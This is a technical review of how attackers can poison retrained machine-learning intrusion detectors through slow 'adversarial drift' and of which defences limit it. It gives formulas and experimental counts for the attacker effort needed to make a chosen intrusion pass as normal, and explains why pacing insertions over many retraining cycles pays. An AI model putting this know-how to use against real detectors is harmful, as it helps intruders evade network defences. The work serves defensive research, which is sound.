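# Hardening machine-learning intrusion detection against adversarial drift: recommendations and open research questions

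## How retraining lets an attacker move a detector

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches activity on a network or a single computer and raises alerts about suspected attacks. Older systems use signature-based detection, in which experts describe known attacks as patterns and the software raises an alert when traffic matches one. This works for attacks that somebody has already analysed, but Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that it often fails against new ones. Researchers therefore began to build detectors that learn their rules from data.

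Some learned detectors train on labelled examples of both normal traffic and attacks. An anomaly detector instead builds a model of normal activity and flags whatever departs from it, so it needs no examples of attacks and can in principle catch one that nobody has seen before. Its input may be the content of packets or web requests, or only flow records, which summarise a network connection (duration, bytes, packets, ports) but omit its content. The software turns each item into a list of numeric features, which is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and "normal" is a region of that space.

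The region moves over time. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in the journal version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, give two causes: network traffic varies strongly with the time of day, and the system calls on a computer depend on which applications it runs. Concept drift is any change over time in the data, or in what the data mean, that makes a trained model less accurate. Concept drift that nobody intends is ordinary drift. A detector that never adapts to it will raise more and more false alarms about harmless novelties, so operators retrain. In each retraining cycle, they collect recent data, update the model and put the new version into service. Before it goes into service, the new version is called a candidate model. In the extreme case, a detector updates itself after every new data point.

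Retraining on recent data is vulnerable because anyone who can send traffic to the network can contribute some of that data, and no analyst can check all of it by hand. Kloft and Laskov compare the attacker to a user with "append" but not "write" permission, who can add to the training data but cannot alter or delete it.

### Adversarial drift and its neighbours

Poisoning is any attack that works by influencing a model's training data. An inserted point is a training example that the attacker has caused to exist. *THUTMOSE* (2016), a BAE Systems study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, uses the term adversarial drift for the kind of poisoning discussed here, in which an attacker adds harmless-looking data over many retraining cycles until the model accepts something it used to flag. Slow poisoning is poisoning done this way, in steps too small to notice.

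In evasion, the attacker changes the attack so that a deployed model misses it, but the model stays the same. Successful adversarial drift moves the decision boundary so that the model accepts the attack undisguised, from any sender. A backdoor also comes from poisoning, but it makes the model err only when a chosen pattern is present, so a defender who tests a candidate model on ordinary traffic could miss it entirely. Adversarial drift shifts the accepted region as a whole, so the defender has at least some chance of seeing it.

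The usual way to sort such attacks uses three axes that Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006 and restated in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter training through control over some of the data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit the errors of a finished model. The second, security violation, describes the kind of error the attacker wants. Integrity attacks get hostile input accepted as normal, while availability attacks cause so many errors, usually false alarms, that the system or the service behind it becomes unusable. The third, specificity, is a spectrum from targeted attacks, which concern one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any input in a broad class will do.

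Adversarial drift, as the term applies here, is a targeted causative attack on integrity. The attacker has a particular intrusion in mind and works on the training data until the detector classes it as normal. The neighbouring attacks fall elsewhere:

| Attack | Influence | Security violation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial drift | Causative | Integrity | Targeted |
| Backdoor | Causative | Integrity | Targeted at inputs that carry the pattern |
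| Evasion | Exploratory | Integrity | Either |
| Flooding the analysts with junk alerts | Exploratory | Availability | Usually indiscriminate |

The points an attacker inserts can be harmless in themselves, as a spam-filtering example in the 2010 paper shows. An attacker who plans to send a certain sales pitch first sends messages that use the same words in a different order and sell nothing. A filter that only counts words cannot tell these messages from the pitch, so if it retrains on them as legitimate mail, it will let the pitch through. None of these messages is spam, so a person who inspected them all and labelled them honestly would still give them the labels the attacker wants.

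### One detector, one target

The amount of work such an attack takes is known exactly for one very simple detector, which stores the mean of $n$ training points and accepts a new point if it lies within a distance $r$ of that mean. In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) attribute this detector's popularity in intrusion detection to its low computational cost, and report that suitable parallel hardware can process over 3 gigabits per second with it. A standard mathematical device called a kernel can also make the sphere of accepted points correspond to a complicated region of the original data.

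The attacker wants the detector to accept an intrusion whose point lies at a distance $D$ from the mean, where $D$ is greater than the radius $r$. We assume that the detector starts from clean data and that the radius stays constant, which is realistic in that operators tend to set it by hand after looking at false alarms. We also assume that only points the detector accepts enter the training data, so the attacker cannot simply send the intrusion itself a thousand times. Finally, we assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and its current state. This favors the attacker, though perhaps less than it appears, because someone who can listen to the same traffic can build much the same model.

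For the intrusion to pass, the mean must travel a distance $D-r$ towards it. The most useful point that the attacker can insert lies on the straight line from the mean to the target, right at the edge of the accepted region. Adding it to the $n$ existing points moves the mean by

$$\frac{r}{n+1}\approx\frac{r}{n}.$$

With $n=1{,}000$, one inserted point can move the mean by about a thousandth of the radius. But the accepted region moves with the mean, so the next inserted point can lie slightly further out and still be accepted.

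What happens over many steps depends on whether the detector keeps its old data. Suppose first that it keeps everything. The training set grows with each point, so each new point counts for less than the one before, and after $i$ inserted points the total movement is

$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n+i}\right)\le r\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $D-r$ and solving for $i$ gives the attacker effort, meaning the number of inserted points needed to make the chosen attack pass as normal:

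$$i \approx n\left(e^{(D-r)/r}-1\right).$$

Now suppose that the detector holds a fixed number of points and drops an old one whenever a new one arrives. The weight of a new point stays at $1/n$ for ever, every step moves the mean by $r/n$, and the effort is only

$$i \approx \frac{n(D-r)}{r}.$$

For $n=1{,}000$ and a target five radii out, the first formula gives about 53,600 points and the second gives 4,000.

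Both results agree with the published ones. Barreno and colleagues state the exponential bound in their 2006 paper for the case where some clean data exist before the attack begins. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in the technical-report version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, credit the analysis of this case to a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph and give their own proof of the bound. The linear result is Kloft and Laskov's contribution, and they call it "surprisingly pessimistic". They also object that the exponential bound applies to a detector that never forgets old data, which can therefore hardly adjust to legitimate change, the reason for retraining it.

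The number of points the attacker needs depends somewhat on which old point the detector drops. The figure of 4,000 is exact when the update removes a point's worth of weight from the current mean ("average-out"), and it holds on average when the detector drops a random point. Kloft and Laskov regard dropping the oldest point as essentially equivalent. The growth is still linear in that case, but the constant is smaller, because the oldest point usually lies behind the moving mean and dropping it pushes the mean further in the attacker's direction. For the same example, the recursion gives roughly 2,200 points, a little over half as many.

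Another rule drops the stored point nearest to the new one, which may keep the training set varied but does not stop an attacker from moving the mean. Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 training points in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions, and the mean moved in proportion to the number of inserted points. With few dimensions, the attack was about as slow as against a detector that keeps every point. It sped up as the number of dimensions rose, and at the highest dimensions it was faster than under the average-out rule. Traffic data tends to have many features, so the rule offers little protection.

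### Why patience pays

The formulas above assume that the detector updates after every point, but most retraining happens in batches. Barreno and colleagues analyzed this case. In each cycle, the detector rejects any inserted point farther than $r$ from the old mean, so the mean moves by less than $r$ per cycle, however many points the attacker sends. Putting the whole attack into one cycle is wasteful, and it cannot reach a distant target.

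By the same reasoning, an attacker in the running example, with all data kept, needs about 3.1 million inserted points to finish in five retraining cycles. An attacker with ten cycles needs about 164,000, and one with a hundred needs about 58,000, not far above the 53,600 needed under continuous updating. An attacker with more time therefore needs far fewer points and sends them at a far lower rate. This explains the advantage of slow poisoning and is a reason to distrust a test that covers only two or three retraining cycles.

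But a target five radii out exaggerates the benefit of keeping all the data. Kloft and Laskov measured how far real attacks lay from the boundary in a set of web requests and found distances of about 0.06 to 0.18 of a radius. For an intrusion 0.18 radii beyond the boundary and $n=1{,}000$, the exponential formula gives about 197 points and the linear one 180. The exponential is still nearly linear at that range, so keeping old data adds almost no protection.

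Kloft and Laskov's experiment in which the attacker had full control of the data supports the same conclusion. The normal traffic was 2,950 web requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and the attacks came from 20 classes generated with Metasploit, a penetration-testing toolkit. With 250 training points and the nearest-point rule, the mean moved at about half the theoretical speed for average-out. Kloft and Laskov attribute the shortfall to the approximations needed to turn ideal points into actual requests. Every attack still succeeded after the attacker had replaced a number of points equal to at most 35 percent of the training set's size.

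### Ordinary traffic pulls back

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. On a working network most points come from other people, and this changes the result more than anything else in the model.

Let $a$ be the attacker's share, the fraction of the data used for retraining that he controls, and let $m$ be the distance by which the mean has already moved towards the target. A new point comes from the attacker with probability $a$ and pushes the mean forward by $r/n$. Otherwise it comes from ordinary traffic, which on average still sits at the original mean, and it pulls the mean back by $m/n$. The pull grows as the mean moves away, while the push stays the same. They balance when $a\,r=(1-a)\,m$, that is, when

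$$m=\frac{a\,r}{1-a}.$$

An attacker who controls a fixed share of the training data can move the mean only a limited distance on average, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov prove this for average-out updating and show that the variation of individual runs around this average vanishes as the window and the number of steps grow. With 5 percent of the training data, the attacker can hold the mean about 0.05 radii from its true position. With 20 percent the distance is 0.25 radii, and with 50 percent it is one radius. To reach the target at five radii, the attacker would have to supply at least 80 percent of the data.

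The ceiling also means that an attacker gains little by persisting. With $a$ at 10 percent and $n=1{,}000$, the mean covers 95 percent of its eventual distance after about 3,300 points, about 330 of them sent by the attacker. Continuing for another year moves it almost no further. By the same argument, keeping all the old data does not change the balance point and only slows the approach to it. Kloft and Laskov rightly consider this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound, because an attacker can overcome that bound by sending exponentially many points, whereas an attacker below the critical share fails however many points it sends.

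They calculated the critical share for each of the 20 attack classes from the distances they had measured. The shares ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 percent. They then simulated one of the attacks, an exploit against Microsoft's IIS web server with a predicted critical share of 15.2 percent. The attack failed at a share of 14 percent and succeeded at 16 percent. This result closely matches the prediction, but it covers only one exploit and one institute's traffic.

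Whether 5 to 15 percent is a lot depends on where the detector is deployed. Kloft and Laskov argue that on a busy public site, matching that much legitimate traffic may take more effort than the break-in is worth. On an internal server that handles a few hundred requests a day, it takes very little, and the theory offers no protection there.

### What the ceiling rests on

The result has a short proof and a long list of conditions, and some of them matter a good deal in practice.

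The first is that the detector accepts all ordinary points at every stage of the attack. In reality a displaced sphere leaves some ordinary traffic outside. The detector rejects those points, they no longer pull the mean back, and the attacker's share of what remains goes up. If enough of them drop out, the mean can run away. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse a second version in which the detector rejects ordinary points outside the sphere, but a safeguard watches the false-positive rate, the fraction of ordinary traffic that raises an alert. When that rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the system returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating. The ceiling, measured in radii, then becomes

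$$\frac{a+\alpha(1-a)}{(1-a)(1-\alpha)}.$$

For an attacker's share of 10 percent and a false-positive limit of 0.5 percent, which the tests suggested was a workable threshold, the bound is 0.117 radii, compared with 0.111 without the correction. The guarantee is therefore almost as strong, provided that someone can measure the false-positive rate reliably. The proof also assumes that ordinary traffic is symmetric about its mean, which may not be true of real traffic.

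A more troublesome condition is that ordinary traffic stays centred on its original mean, when drift in that traffic is what made retraining necessary. If normal traffic drifts, the ceiling applies at best to the distance from a moving centre. Drift towards the attacker's target moves the detector part of the way there, and drift in any direction makes the attack harder to notice. Operators would probably most like to know how far an attacker can move a detector while the network is also changing, which is a harder question than the theory covers.

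The model also treats the attacker's share, $a$, as a known constant. In practice, an attacker can raise it for a while, for instance by sending more at night when others send less, and the detector's operator may have no good estimate of it. These formulas hold for a detector defined by a mean and a radius, and a more elaborate model could be easier or harder to move.

### Where a defender can intervene

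Each quantity in the example corresponds to something a defender can change. The algorithm determines how far one accepted point can shift the model. One point can shift the mean by up to $r/n$ in whatever direction the attacker chooses, but other ways of summarising the same data give extreme points less weight.

Features determine how far the intrusion lies from normal traffic and whether the attacker can produce the points he needs. When Kloft and Laskov took the attacker's role, they found that an ideal point in feature space may not correspond to any valid web request, and the requests they built to approximate such points grew long enough to be conspicuous.

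Limiting the attacker's share of the training data is the only measure discussed here that can defeat an attack outright. An operator can do this directly by controlling which traffic enters the training set and how much of it any one source can supply.

Monitoring supplies the false-positive limit, without which Kloft and Laskov's ceiling may not hold. More generally, monitoring includes any drift monitor, a test that compares recent data or predictions with a reference and signals a change. Ordinary drift also sets off these monitors, and the operator cannot tell from the signal alone who caused the change. BAE Systems says its results should help designers with algorithms, features and monitoring. Kloft and Laskov's ceiling is a strong argument for adding control of the training data to that list.

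## Choosing algorithms that limit the influence of training data

Choosing a learning algorithm that limits how far any one training point can move the detector forces an attacker to send many points, which takes time and makes the attack more likely to be noticed. This defence works even when nobody recognises the attack, because it does not depend on telling hostile points from harmless ones. It also helps with accidents, such as a misconfigured server that fills a day's training data with junk.

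Limiting the influence of training data also limits how fast the detector can learn. A newly installed service first shows up as a small set of unusual points, and an algorithm that gives such sets little weight will keep raising alarms about it.

### Robust statistics and ANTIDOTE

Robust statistics studies estimates that a minority of bad data cannot ruin. Its tools include the influence function, which measures how far an estimate moves when someone adds a little data at a chosen value, and the breakdown point, the fraction of bad data at which an attacker can move the estimate any distance. The mean has a breakdown point of zero because a single point placed far enough away can move it any distance. The median has a breakdown point of one half, and adding a point a million units away moves it no more than adding one just past the middle.

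The mean-and-radius detector of the previous section already has some protection, because it trains only on points that it accepts. How much would a median add? Suppose that ordinary traffic, measured along the line towards the attacker's target, follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and that the detector accepts anything within $r=3s$ of its centre. An attacker with share $a$ can hold the mean at a distance of $ar/(1-a)$. Against a median, he puts all his points on the far side. The median then settles at the distance $m$ where ordinary traffic alone makes up the lower half of the data:

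$$(1-a)\,F(m)=\tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $F(m)$ is the fraction of ordinary traffic that lies below $m$.

| Attacker's share | Displacement of the mean | Displacement of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 s | 0.07 s |
| 10% | 0.33 s | 0.14 s |
| 20% | 0.75 s | 0.32 s |
| 40% | 2.00 s | 0.97 s |

The median cuts the displacement by slightly more than half. On these assumptions, the share an attacker needs for the web attacks Kloft and Laskov measured would rise from 5.7–15.3 percent to 12.5–29 percent. The gap should be wider with many features, because the radius has to cover the spread in all directions at once, while the spread along any one direction stays small.

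Using a median instead of a mean limits the influence of poisoned training data, but it can also make the poisoned points harder to detect. To move a mean efficiently, an attacker must place points at the edge of the accepted region, where they may look odd, whereas moving a median only requires points on the right side of it. If the attacker controls 10 percent of the data, points 0.14 standard deviations from the centre are enough, and an outlier filter will not distinguish these from normal traffic. Robust statistics was designed mainly to handle gross errors, which slow poisoning does not have to include.

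The best-known application to network traffic is *ANTIDOTE* (2009), by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues. They studied a detector that monitors traffic volumes on all the links of a backbone network at once. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions along which the volumes vary most. The detector treats variation along these directions as normal and raises an alert when too much of a new measurement falls outside them. An attacker who plans to flood a route can add extra traffic to it during training. The added variation draws one of the principal directions towards the route, so the later flood looks like normal variation.

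Ordinary PCA is easy to mislead in this way because variance depends on squared distances, so a few large values dominate it. ANTIDOTE instead looks for directions with a large spread using a robust measure based on medians, and it also sets the alert threshold more robustly. Rubinstein and colleagues tested both methods against poisoning within one training period and against "boiling frog" poisoning, in which the added traffic grows from week to week. Poisoning badly distorted the ordinary PCA model but affected ANTIDOTE much less, and ANTIDOTE also kept a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

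This is the strongest direct support for robust algorithms in intrusion detection, but it comes from a case that favours them. The attack on PCA adds variation, so it needs at least some large values, and a robust measure of spread discounts those. The benefit is probably smaller where an attack can succeed with ordinary-looking points, as with the median above.

### Thutmose's comparison of learners

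In the Thutmose study, which ran from September 2013 to November 2015, BAE Systems asked which common algorithms are easiest to shift by inserting training data. The team surveyed the intrusion-detection literature and chose four common, fairly simple anomaly detectors. Its clearest comparison uses toy data in which each "normal" point is a colour, given by red, green and blue values drawn from a normal distribution around a mid grey. Starting from 1,000 training points, the team counted how many points it had to insert before each detector accepted a green-yellow that all four had initially flagged.

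They counted several times, first with an attack designed for the specific algorithm and then with general-purpose search methods that use only the detector's scores.

| Detector | Attack designed for the algorithm | Range over four general-purpose searches |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 545 | 578–839 |
| K-means | 13 | 13–360 |
| Hidden Markov model | 6 | 6–10 |

The centroid detector is the same as the mean-and-radius detector. By the formulas in the previous section, 545 inserted points correspond to a moderately distant target, roughly 1.4 to 1.5 radii from the mean, so the result is unsurprising.

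A k-means detector sorts the training data into a fixed number of clusters, then draws a separate boundary around the centre of each. This suits traffic with several distinct kinds of normal behaviour, but the attacker only has to move the nearest cluster, whose centre is an average of that cluster's points alone. The same formulas apply, with a smaller $n$ and probably a shorter distance to cover. In general, a more flexible model seems to let fewer points determine each part of the boundary.

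A hidden Markov model treats its input as a sequence of symbols produced by a system that moves between unseen states. Training estimates how likely each state is to follow another and how likely each symbol is in each state. The detector flags a new sequence as anomalous if its probability under the model falls below a threshold. Symbol frequencies largely determine that probability. If a symbol is rare in the training data, a few more examples can multiply its estimated frequency, which would explain why six points were enough.

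The same sensitivity can also block an attack. In an earlier experiment from the project, BAE Systems found that if a colour value never occurred in training, any sequence containing it received a probability close to zero. The detector would then reject every inserted point with that value, so the attacker could not introduce it. The team excluded such training sets from that experiment. Rejecting unseen values is poor protection in practice, because the detector would also reject harmless ones. The effect also matters less for packet contents, because there are only 256 possible byte values and a large sample is likely to include most of them.

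All these counts assume that the attacker knows the detector and that no ordinary traffic arrives during the attack to offset its effect on the model. They are useful for ranking the algorithms on one easy problem, but they are weak evidence of how many points an attacker would need on a working network.

### From colours to packets

BAE Systems then tested HMMPayl, an open-source detector that applies hidden Markov models to the bytes in network packets. The normal traffic came from DARPA'99, an old and much-criticised public dataset. The team argued that the dataset's faults affect measurements of accuracy more than measurements of how far a model can be shifted. The first target was an overflow attack on Microsoft's IIS web server, spread over seven packet payloads. On average, inserting points equal to 0.486 percent of the training set got all seven past the detector. With 15,000 training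 points, it took no more than 15 inserted points to get any single payload in that collection of attacks past the detector.

But the payloads in that collection were very uniform, and many consisted mostly of the same two bytes repeated. A detector that learns to accept one such payload has learned most of what it needs to accept the others. With a more varied set of attacks and 500 training points, the mean rose to 36.5 inserted points, or 7.3 percent of the training set, and the median to 21 points, or 4.2 percent. Some payloads needed one point, and the hardest needed 254, about half the training set.

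Within a single detector, the choice of attack changed the measured effort by a factor of more than 200, compared with a factor of about 90 between the best and worst algorithms in the colour experiment. A statement such as "hidden Markov models fail at half a percent" is therefore close to meaningless without the attack's target. An operator would do better to ask which of the attacks that matter on their own network is easiest, since the attacker can choose among them.

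### Did McPAD resist, or did the attack fail?

The fourth algorithm was the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the training data. Only some training points, the support vectors, determine where the boundary runs. On the colour data, this boundary was much easier to move than the centroid detector's.

A plausible reason for this is that, in the method's standard formulation, a support vector can have a weight of up to $1/(\nu n)$, whereas each of $n$ points has a weight of $1/n$ in a mean. Here $\nu$ is roughly the fraction of training points that the operator is willing to leave outside the boundary. With $\nu$ at 1 percent, one well-placed point can count a hundred times as much as it would in a mean.

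BAE Systems could not make McPAD, an open-source detector for web traffic, accept the target as normal, even though McPAD consists of several such SVMs. The attack designed for SVMs had worked on normally distributed colours but did not work on packet data. The general-purpose searches often raised the target's score, but the alert threshold rose at least as fast, so the target stayed anomalous. The team concluded that McPAD's methods appear relatively secure against adversarial drift.

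The moving threshold is the best argument that the resistance is real. If retraining always raises the threshold along with the target's score, an attacker makes no progress however many points they send, but nobody has shown that retraining must have this effect. For the centroid detector, the same team found that recomputing the threshold made the attacker's work easier, and that the most resistant of four configurations used a fixed threshold and kept all old data.

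The evidence on the other side is stronger. The specialised attack failed because it suited only one kind of data, as BAE Systems itself noted. The general searches were already unreliable on three features. Against the same k-means detector, one succeeded with 13 points and another needed 360. McPAD uses 160 features by default, which makes the search far harder. Computing time was also limited. Against HMMPayl, a genetic algorithm on the laboratory's cluster took about 26 hours to produce five inserted points, even with only 200 training packets. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had shown in 2012 that an attacker can poison the two-class version of the SVM by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to a training point does the most damage.

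McPAD's result is best read as a failed attack. The detector may be robust, or it may merely be hard to search, and the experiment could not show which.

### Autoencoders: one group, two results

Detectors based on autoencoders also resisted poisoning at first, but a later attack succeeded. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter code and then reconstructs the input from that code. It learns to reconstruct normal data well, so a large reconstruction error signals an anomaly. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison autoencoders that monitor industrial plants and retrain on recent readings. They used data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the dataset, and they suggested that neural detectors of physical processes are more robust than those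 used on malware or images.

A year later, the same two researchers, now working with Biggio, reported the opposite in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021). They generated poison with the same two methods. One moves in steps from normal readings towards the planned attack, and the other follows gradients back through the training process. They tested both methods on seven SWaT attacks that falsify a water-level sensor, for instance to make a tank overflow, against detectors that read 2, 10, 20 or 30 time steps at once. The stepwise method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and detector, and the gradient method in 20. Successful attempts used between 1 and 39 poisoning sequences.

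The 2021 paper does not discuss the earlier result, but its experiments point to the detector's settings as the cause of the reversal. The most important setting is the alert threshold, the reconstruction error above which the detector raises an alarm. At a threshold of 0.2, two attacks that change the sensor value gradually succeeded after one or two poisoning sequences at every input length. When Kravchik and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1, one of the two failed at all but the shortest input length. They also found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 on the SWaT data without causing false alarms. A defender could thus change the outcome considerably by adjusting the threshold, and differences in such settings may well explain why the same group found resistance to poisoning in one year and vulnerability in the next.

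Longer inputs usually helped too, because a falsified reading then has to be consistent with more of the readings around it. They lowered the detector's F1 score only slightly, from 0.846 with single time steps to 0.824 with sequences of 40. The F1 score combines the fraction of alerts that are correct with the fraction of attacks detected, and ranges from 0 to 1.

The network's design also limited the attacker. The training data lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the final layer could only produce outputs between −1 and 1. In tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues observed that an attacker with unlimited time could make the model accept any target except one that this restriction ruled out. This is a hard limit on drift, which a centroid detector lacks. However, it only excludes extreme values, and many attacks stay within the normal range, such as falsely reporting a low water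 level in a tank that is sometimes low.

These findings may not apply to network traffic. An attacker who controls a sensor supplies all of its readings, whereas an attacker who sends traffic to a network supplies only some of the traffic. Physical laws also link the readings from an industrial process, which may make gradual changes harder to fake there than in a stream of web requests.

### Ensembles

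An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. BAE Systems recommends ensembles, arguing that an attacker would have to shift all of the models, but its own experiments give this little support. Inserted points amounting to 0.486 percent of the training set compromised HMMPayl, an ensemble of hidden Markov models. McPAD is also an ensemble, but the team still had only limited success when it attacked a single SVM instead, so the ensemble was probably not McPAD's main protection.

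Models of the same type trained on the same data are likely to respond similarly to an inserted point, so averaging their scores makes the system little harder to attack than a single model. An ensemble should help more if its members differ and each can raise an alert alone. The attacker must then mislead every member, which takes at least as much effort as misleading the most resistant one, and may take more if the points that shift one model don't help against another.

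Kravchik and colleagues tested a pair of autoencoders on artificial signals, one reading 2 time steps and the other 22. For a moderate attack, the attacker needed 5 poisoning sequences against the short-input detector alone, 3 against the long-input one alone and 12 against the pair. For a slightly larger attack, the numbers were 8, 5 and 62. Poisoning the two detectors separately would have taken only 13 sequences in the second case, so poisoning one seems to have interfered with poisoning the other.

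The experiment is small, with one type of attack and no real plant data. The pair also combines both detectors' false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 0.5 percent of ordinary inputs, the pair can wrongly flag up to 1 percent. The operator may then have to loosen both thresholds, which would reduce the protection.

The detector that differs most from a learned one is one that does not learn from traffic. BAE Systems recommends running a signature-based detector alongside the anomaly detector, since poisoning cannot change a stored pattern. This is a sensible and inexpensive measure that removes the attacker's easiest option, teaching the anomaly detector to accept a well-known exploit. Attacks without a signature can still be detected only by the learned model.

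### Larger training sets

The colour experiments also led BAE Systems to recommend large training sets. The effect of a single inserted point on the hidden Markov model fell almost exactly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set, and for every algorithm the number of points an attacker needed rose in proportion to $n$. But that number stayed the same as a share of the training set. In one series it was about 0.37 percent for one target colour and 0.73 percent for another.

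How much protection a larger training set gives depends on where the extra data come from. Suppose a network produces 10,000 training points a day and a detector fails when inserted points equal 0.486 percent of the training set. An attacker needs 486 points if the operator trains on the last 10 days and 4,860 if the operator trains on the last 100, or about 49 a day in either case. The longer window prolongs the attack, which gives the operator more chances to notice it, but the detector also takes ten times as long to adjust to legitimate change.

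Collecting more data per day can protect the model by lowering the attacker's share of the training data. If the operator can pool traffic from ten comparable sites, an attacker who can reach only one of them has to send ten times as much per day to keep the same share.

### Certificates against an attacker who adapts

Experimental findings of robustness depend on the attacks researchers thought to try, as the autoencoder results show. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a mathematical guarantee that no poisoning within stated limits can change a result by more than a stated amount.

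Most certificates assume a static attacker, who corrupts a dataset once, before training starts. In slow poisoning, the attacker can watch how the detector responds and choose the next point accordingly. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, offer what they believe is the first general method for certifying a learner against this stronger attacker. In their model, a learner updates its parameters $\theta$ after every data point. With probability $\epsilon$, which corresponds to the attacker's share of the data, the point comes from an attacker who knows everything about the learner and may choose any point from an allowed set. Otherwise it comes from the ordinary distribution. A function $\ell(\theta)$ measures the damage at parameters $\theta$, and the certificate gives an upper bound on the average damage over an unlimited time.

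The bound rests on a neat argument. Choose any function $\lambda$ of the parameters, and write $\theta'$ for the parameters after the next update. Then

$$\text{average damage}\;\le\;\max_{\theta,\,z}\Big(\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)\Big),$$

where the maximum runs over all possible parameters $\theta$ and all points $z$ that the attacker may insert. Over a long run, the $\lambda$ terms of successive steps cancel, apart from the first and the last, whose contribution to the average shrinks to nothing. The average of the bracket therefore equals the average damage, and an average cannot exceed a maximum.

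With $\lambda=0$, the bound is useless because it gives only the worst damage that any parameters could cause. A well-chosen $\lambda$ accounts for how hard it is to reach the bad parameters and stay there. Bose and colleagues restrict $\lambda$ to quadratic functions, among which a computer can find a good choice efficiently.

One of their two worked cases estimates a mean by moving the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new point. This is a slightly different form of the average-out detector from the previous section. If the attacker's points must lie within a distance $R$ of the true mean, a short calculation shows that he can displace the estimate by at most $\epsilon R$ on average, or 0.1 radii if he supplies 10 percent of the points. Kloft and Laskov's ceiling at the same share is slightly higher, at 0.111 radii, because their accepted region moves with the model and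 the attacker's points can move with it.

The other case is a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The defence here is regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that keeps any run of points from pushing them too far. Bose and colleagues computed certificates for pairs of image classes, such as handwritten ones and sevens, with 1 to 5 percent of the data poisoned. They then ran three kinds of attack, and none did more damage than the certified worst case. They also chose the learning rate and penalty strength by minimising a weighted sum of the loss on clean data and the certified worst case. Poor settings increased both the certified worst case and the damage from actual attacks.

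Tuning an algorithm's settings on similar learning problems may be the most useful part of this work for intrusion detection, but those problems have to be available. When the task was to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, the other digits provided them. A network operator would need clean traffic from comparable networks.

Bose and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, images and ratings of chatbot answers, but not on network traffic. They have no certificate for autoencoders, hidden Markov models or other non-linear learners. They assume that ordinary data come from a fixed distribution, which excludes ordinary drift, and that the attacker's share of the data is a known constant. They also assume that the attacker's allowed points form a fixed set, whereas a real detector's filter changes as the model does.

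The certificate also covers long-run average damage, which can stay low over a year even if the detector fails for ten minutes, and that may be all an intruder needs. The defender can choose a damage function that concentrates on a particular intrusion, but then has to know in advance which one to worry about.

### Adversarial training of stream learners

Another approach, adversarial training, includes examples of the attack in the training data so that the model learns to handle them. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested it on five learners that update continuously as data arrive, two of them single decision trees and three ensembles of such trees. They used IoTID20, a labelled intrusion dataset from a network of household-type connected devices. The defence applies the attack to a copy of each training batch, which may already be poisoned, and trains on both the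 original and the altered copy.

In the first attack, the attacker mislabels a fraction of the training examples. The F1 scores below show the ordinary learner before the slash and the adversarially trained one after it.

| Learner | No poisoning | 40% of labels wrong | All labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 0.914 / 0.006 | 0.914 / 0.006 | 0.006 / 0.006 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 0.914 / 0.914 | 0.914 / 0.006 | 0.006 / 0.778 |
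| Leveraging bagging | 0.911 / 0.550 | 0.259 / 0.409 | 0.006 / 0.661 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.914 / 0.133 | 0.860 / 0.064 | 0.006 / 0.006 |
| Streaming random patches | 0.911 / 0.124 | 0.391 / 0.191 | 0.049 / 0.904 |

Nwokoye and colleagues highlight the score of 0.904 in the bottom right corner of the table, where adversarial training appears to restore the performance of a learner whose labels are all wrong. Without any poisoning, however, the defence lowered the scores of four of the five learners, three of them to almost zero. With 40 percent of the labels wrong, it helped only one learner.

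The defence probably succeeds at 100 percent because the data had only two classes, as the accuracy figures suggest. With two classes, changing a wrong label gives the right one, so when the attacker has reversed every label, the defence's extra copies carry the correct labels. When the data are clean, the copies add a wrong label for every right one. If so, the defence works best when every label has been reversed, which is the case an operator would notice first.

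Even the good scores are suspect, because a model that gives every input the same label would have an accuracy of 0.942 and an F1 score of 0.914 on data where 94.2 percent of the examples carry that label. Three of the five ordinary learners have these scores on clean data. The score of 0.006 is what a model would get by always giving the other label. The two Hoeffding trees that seem unaffected by 40 percent wrong labels may have learned nothing that the poisoning could damage.

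The second attack leaves the labels unchanged and adds random noise of up to 10 percent of each feature's range. It did little harm when every example was noisy. The ordinary learners still scored between 0.914 and 0.937, and adversarial training lowered all five scores. At 40 percent poisoning, adversarial training helped two of the ensembles, raising leveraging bagging from 0.709 to 0.921. Across both attacks and the three poisoning levels, adversarial training lowered the F1 score in 18 of 30 comparisons.

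Neither attack closely resembles adversarial drift. An attacker who can only send traffic does not usually control its labels, and random noise does not steer a model towards accepting a particular intrusion. The test also favoured adversarial training, because the model was trained on examples generated by the same attack it was tested against. Adversarial training still did more harm than good, so operators currently have little reason to prefer it to a robust estimate or a pair of dissimilar detectors.

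## Choosing features that are costly for an attacker to change

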